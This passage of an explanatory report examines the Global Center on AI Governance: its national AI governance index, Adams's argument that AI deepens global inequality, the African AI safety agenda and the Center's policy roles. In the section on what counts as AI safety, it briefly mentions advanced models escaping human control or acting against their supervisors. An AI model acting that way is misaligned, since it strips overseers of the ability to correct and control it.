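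The gap in policy scores is harder to explain. Oxford Insights gave the country 16.00 for policy capacity, while the Center gave it 54.75 for AI Policy. Perhaps Oxford Insights was looking for a dedicated AI plan, while the Center gives credit for AI provisions in a general digital law. The Code may also have come too late for Oxford Insights to count it.

The OECD.AI Index covers policy too, but Adeleke and colleagues note that it also tracks research and development, infrastructure, skills and international cooperation. A country with strong laboratories, such as South Korea, can earn credit there for work that the Center doesn't count. The Global AI Index, by the British news company Tortoise Media, differs even more from the Center's index because it measures national AI capacity, including innovation and investment. China, Singapore and South Korea all ranked in the top ten of its 2024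 edition. These rankings don't contradict the Center's. Tortoise's is more useful to an investor looking for engineers and data centres, while the Center's is more useful to a campaigner looking for legal rights to invoke.

### Is it fair to rank countries that barely use AI?

South Sudan, Afghanistan and Chad rank lowest. Their governments have more urgent problems than AI, and perhaps little AI to regulate, so marking them down for having no AI rules can seem unfair.

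The objection is weaker than it looks, because AI often arrives without a government deciding to adopt it. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, writes in his foreword to the 2026 report that AI comes in through procurement, vendors' platforms and ordinary office software. Some governments with almost no AI policy are already misusing AI, so people in those countries would benefit from protection now. Researchers documented cases in Uganda and Myanmar, which scored 5.62 and 1.82 for AI Policy.

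The objection still has some force, because the Index doesn't measure how much AI a country uses. South Sudan and Tunisia both scored zero for AI Policy, but the Index doesn't show whether that zero matters more in one country than in the other. Opp also warns against reading low implementation scores simply as a lack of ambition, since they reflect shortages of money, staff and infrastructure.

Poverty also lowers the total score more directly. Enabling Conditions account for about 24 of the 71 points between Norway and South Sudan. But governments of poor countries can still write rules. Ethiopia scored 33.56 for AI Policy, ahead of New Zealand's 29.94, helped by a 2024 data protection law that requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions. New Zealand still finished 14 points higher overall, almost entirely because of its Enabling Conditions.

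## What does the Center argue about AI and inequality, and who listens?

Most of the countries at the bottom of the Index have little AI of their own, and Adams expects this to harm them. In *The New Empire of AI*, Adams (2024) argues that AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries in ways that resemble how European empires worked. This argument is why the Center takes such a broad view of "AI safety" and has put so much effort into getting African researchers into international meetings.

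### How AI would widen the gap

Adams begins with the World Economic Forum's January 2016 meeting in Davos, where its founder, Klaus Schwab, announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with AI at its centre. Cyril Ramaphosa, who attended as South Africa's deputy president, later called as president for a commission to plan the country's response. Other governments drew up AI policies too. They had heard that AI would benefit everyone, but Adams thinks this promise hid the fact that large companies were developing AI for profit and that countries which couldn't keep up would lose out.

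Adams (2024) makes her economic case most clearly in *AI Is Bad News for the Global South*, an essay from December 2024. The essay starts with a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. PwC expected 84 per cent of this to go to China, North America and Europe, and only 8 per cent to Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets together. McKinsey, another consultancy, later estimated that generative AI would do most for high-tech industries, banking and retail, and least for agriculture, Africa's largest sector.

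PwC's split is less lopsided than it sounds, because China, North America and Europe already produced roughly two-thirds of the world's output in 2017. Gains divided that way would still widen the gap between these regions and the rest of the world. But the forecast predates modern chatbots, and it isn't evidence of what AI has done.

Adams then explains why poorer countries would struggle to catch up. Only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, by her figures, and African women are 32 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet. Companies also train their models largely on English text, so developers elsewhere have to put in at least twice the effort to make the models useful, often by retraining them on local data.

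AI could also take away jobs that poorer countries already have. Firms in rich countries moved a lot of work abroad because wages there were low, and they may bring it back if software is cheaper still. Adams cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI could fully automate up to 5 per cent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean. For Africa, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, point to Kenya's almost two million digital workers and to Ghana's outsourcing industry, worth about $200 million. Africa could lose jobs to AI even while having too little of it to raise incomes, because a foreign company can replace its call centre in Nairobi with a chatbot whether or not Kenyan firms use AI.

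The comparison with empire is based on more than economics. *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), UCT EthicsLab's account of the book's launch, lists extracting minerals, data and cheap labour, sorting people into categories, and a close alliance between states and private companies as features AI shares with older empires. It names one new feature, which is that AI's empire doesn't need to conquer territory because control comes from data and computing power. Adams belongs to EthicsLab, a University of Cape Town group. Her book has chapters on AI's physical materials, its workers, biometric systems and language. She proposes changing the industry's incentives and moving the production and use of AI away from the wealthy countries.

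Her weakest evidence is about South Africa. She notes that the country's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, has risen since 2018, and concludes that the technological revolution has so far failed to deliver its promised benefits. But a presidential commission could hardly have changed the distribution of income so quickly, and the pandemic and years of power cuts hit the economy in the same period.

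### Could AI narrow the gap instead?

Poor countries may have the most to gain from AI, because they are so short of doctors, teachers and other experts. Kallot (2025), who runs the data company Amini, argues that the Global South can use AI as "an equalizer" and has already begun to. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* gives a more cautious forecast, in which the effect is good, neutral or bad depending on what holds a country back. For example, a diagnostic app might do a lot for a village that has no doctor but very little for one whose clinic has run out of medicine.

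Adams accepts part of this. She describes a researcher in Tanzania building an app to advise farmers on crop diseases and markets, and a laboratory in Ghana designing AI to detect unsafe food, but she says such cases are "still limited in scale and impact". She could also reply that a country can grow richer with AI and still fall further behind. That answers Kallot fairly well, but it fits badly with the word "empire", because people under colonial rule suffered much worse than growing rich more slowly than their rulers.

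Writers who share Adams's general outlook have also urged caution. *Decolonial AI* (2020) defends using colonial history to understand AI, but warns against grand historical narratives and "speaking for the oppressed". In *Too early to tell*, a review of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, whose title is similar to that of Adams's book, Dessewffy finds the industry's direction worrying but its future form far from certain. Adams's prediction of a wider gap is plausible, though much of the evidence for it is other people's predictions. Better economic data wouldn't settle whether AI amounts to a new empire, because that is a matter of interpretation.

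### What counts as AI safety?

Many AI safety researchers worry mainly that someone will use a very capable model to cause mass harm, or that such a model will escape human control. Adams is wary of this emphasis. According to UCT EthicsLab, she connects talk of AI as an existential threat with the struggle between the United States and China to control the technology. That struggle may help explain why governments repeat the warning, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

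*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has 25 authors, seven of them from the Center. They sort the risks into the same groups as the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and fill each group with African cases:

- Malicious use includes surveillance, fraud and political manipulation. Ugandan police said that facial recognition had helped them track down more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the government will use it against opponents. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money.
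- Malfunction includes models that work badly outside the places they were built for. In 2020, Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77 per cent of the time, yet it missed hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region.
- Systemic risks include lost jobs, the water that data centres use, and electronic waste, on which only 11 African countries have a national law or policy.

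Some of the examples involve little or no AI. Segun and colleagues mention rumours during Ebola outbreaks, Nigeria's request for access to Twitter's systems, and the 840 million "cyber threats" that Kenya recorded in three months. These examples show that the countries are vulnerable, which is a reason to worry about AI, but they are not evidence that AI has caused harm. Better evidence may be missing because few people collect it. At a summit in India in February 2026, the AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo said that searching AI incident databases for "Africa" brings up results about African Americans, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

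The difference in priorities is clearest in how the phrase "loss of control" is used. Researchers who study advanced models usually mean that an AI system acts against the people supposed to supervise it. Segun and colleagues use the phrase in a heading, but the text below it is about military drones, mercenaries and militants who might capture AI-enabled weapons. They do count existential risk as part of AI safety. They also doubt that the current design of language models can overcome problems such as unreliable mathematics, though later progress has made that doubt look mistaken.

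This focus makes practical sense because African governments can decide which systems their own police and hospitals buy, but not how an American or Chinese company trains its next model. Still, Segun and colleagues accept that the risks from the most advanced models are universal, so a disaster caused by one would affect Africa too. Not all African researchers treat these risks as secondary. Cecil Abungu, one of the paper's 25 authors, had earlier led *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024).

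Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, went further at the summit in India. According to Digital Watch, he agreed that some scientists should study rogue AI but said the real existential threats to Africa were to democracy, social harmony and human agency. Calling both kinds of threat existential makes each harder to discuss, because protecting an election from fake videos and keeping an advanced model under control are different problems, and work on one does little for the other.

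### The five-point plan

The first edition of the Index supplied the agenda's main evidence that African governments are unprepared. Researchers found work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, even when they counted universities, companies and civil society. Only Kenya had evidence under all three pillars, and part of that was a government plan noting the need for a future strategy. Segun and colleagues propose five remedies:

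1. Governments should base their AI rules on human rights and start with the people most exposed to harm.
2. Africa should have its own AI Safety Institute to test local models, study risks in the region and get enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models.
3. Schools, universities and free online courses should teach people about AI and its risks.
4. A continent-wide early warning system should look for deepfakes and organised disinformation in real time, with tests of its accuracy in at least 25 African languages.
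5. The African Union (AU) should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would be the hardest to build. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues do not estimate what any part of the plan would cost. They want the forum to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 AU members. That looks more promising, because a company can ignore one small market more easily than a whole continent.

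A government could use the early warning system against its critics. The system would monitor social media, messaging and radio, and alert the authorities as well as journalists and community groups. Segun and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition, but they don't set out who would decide what counts as malicious or how to prevent this misuse.

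### The African Hub

The Center and the University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. Adams leads it with Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the university. The hub is one of 13 research labs in the AI4D programme, and for its first three years it will focus on research, training and influencing policy, according to *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025).

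Shock said at the launch that existential risks are important but that "far less attention" had gone to AI's effects on peace and security in African societies. He wants urgent work on election disinformation, surveillance and jobs. He was also more hopeful about what AI can do for Africa than Adams was in her book. He mentioned cheap medical diagnosis, tutoring where teachers are scarce, and tools that predict crop diseases.

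The Hub's stated definition of safety is narrower than the agenda's. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines "safety" as technical work to make systems reliable, and "security" as defending them against deliberate attack. But the Hub's research is broader. One of its main projects brings together community organisations to build a register of AI harms to women and girls and a system for classifying them. The register could supply some of the records that Okolo finds missing.

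The university has started to address the shortage of computing power, although the Hub is not the continental institute that Segun and colleagues have in mind. In February 2026 Shock announced an African Compute Initiative, which will share advanced chips and cloud services with researchers at other African universities.

### What do South Africans know about AI?

To find out what ordinary people think about AI, the African Observatory on Responsible AI added questions to the 21st round of the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which the Human Sciences Research Council runs every year. The survey is nationally representative of people aged 16 and over. Leah Junck, the Center's head of research, and Imani Maliti published the results, based on 3,095 interviews, as *Beyond the Hype*.

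About two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. Speaking in India, Mark Gaffley, its director of legal affairs and operations, gave a higher figure, saying that 75 per cent know very little about AI. With so many interviews, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. He may have counted different answers, or the summary of the session, which also misspells Thigo's name, may be wrong. Most people had learned about AI informally, from sources such as social media and television.

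Gaffley concluded that Africans may be "some way away" from being able to say what they want from AI, and the Center hopes to repeat the survey in other African countries. This conclusion supports the Center's case for public education and makes the warning in *Decolonial AI* more relevant. The Center often promises to bring African perspectives into global debates, but most South Africans probably have no settled view on many questions about AI. For now, the Center mostly brings the views of African experts, which are still useful in discussions that include few of them.

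### Drafting, advising and attending

The Center has taken part in many official processes, but some roles matter much more than others. Its best claim to have shaped policy concerns the AU's 2024 Continental AI Strategy. AI4D calls Adams "a lead drafter" of the strategy, but AI4D funds the Center and does not specify which parts she wrote.

In the 11th of the strategy's 15 action areas, on safety and security, the AU calls for flexible regulation, a yearly conference on AI safety, and a group of experts on AI and peace. It has since appointed the experts. In August 2025, Adams and her co-authors were still pressing for the conference. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy will only work if member states turn it into enforceable rules.

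Adams also helped write recommendations during South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025. She co-chaired the education and digital divide team of Women 20, a group that advises G20 governments, and contributed to a brief estimating that digital inclusion could add more than $2 trillion to G20 economies. The G20 has many such groups, and its governments do not have to follow their advice.

Most of the Center's other official roles are advisory, so it can present its views but other people make the decisions. Adams advises the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) on trust and safety in AI. She and Adeleke belong to a working group, convened by the UN's technology office, on how different countries' AI rules can fit together. Gaffley sits on a UN-backed roundtable on AI in security and defence, which met in Beijing in 2025.

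As secretariat of the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, the Center has regular contact with officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. This contact may be more useful than a seat on a large advisory board, because the officials work on policy in their own countries and can borrow ideas from one another. The network held a closed meeting at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and produced a discussion document from the talks, though the document doesn't commit the members to anything.

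At the same summit, the Center helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of 15 organisations that plans to collect evidence of AI harms and assess systems with the communities that use them. The network's members are mostly civil society and research organisations, so it can publish and campaign but has no official power.

Much of the rest is public speaking. The Center's staff gave more than 70 talks in 2025/26, and Adams recorded a conversation for *AI x Multilateralism*, UN Geneva's series on AI and international cooperation. The Center also planned to launch the second edition of the Index at a side event during the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026. This would put the Index in front of diplomats but wouldn't give the Center a part in the official talks.

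### Has the Index changed any decisions?

The Global Center on AI Governance measures the Index's influence partly by counting citations. It found more than 30 publications that cited the Index in 2025/26, including work by the OECD, the UNDP, the governments of Australia and New Zealand, and Meta, which has commissioned research from the Center. The three examples it highlights are all academic articles, one of them about the Dutch public sector.

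These citations show that officials and researchers know about the Index, but not that it changed what anyone did, since a government can cite a ranking without acting on it. When the Center describes the Index's influence, it gives no example of a country that passed a law, changed its spending or dropped an AI system because of its score. The clearest use of the results so far is by the Center itself, in the African safety agenda.

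No government is known to have attributed a policy change to the second edition either. It has been out for only five months, which is little time to draft a law, so this is weak evidence against its influence.

African governments have been slow to take up the Center's concerns about safety. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) draw on speeches, press releases, public statements and national strategies from across the continent to argue that governments are very interested in AI's opportunities but give comparatively little attention to its safety, partly because they are so eager to catch up economically. Adams has warned these governments that AI could leave them behind and could harm their citizens, and so far they seem more worried about being left behind.
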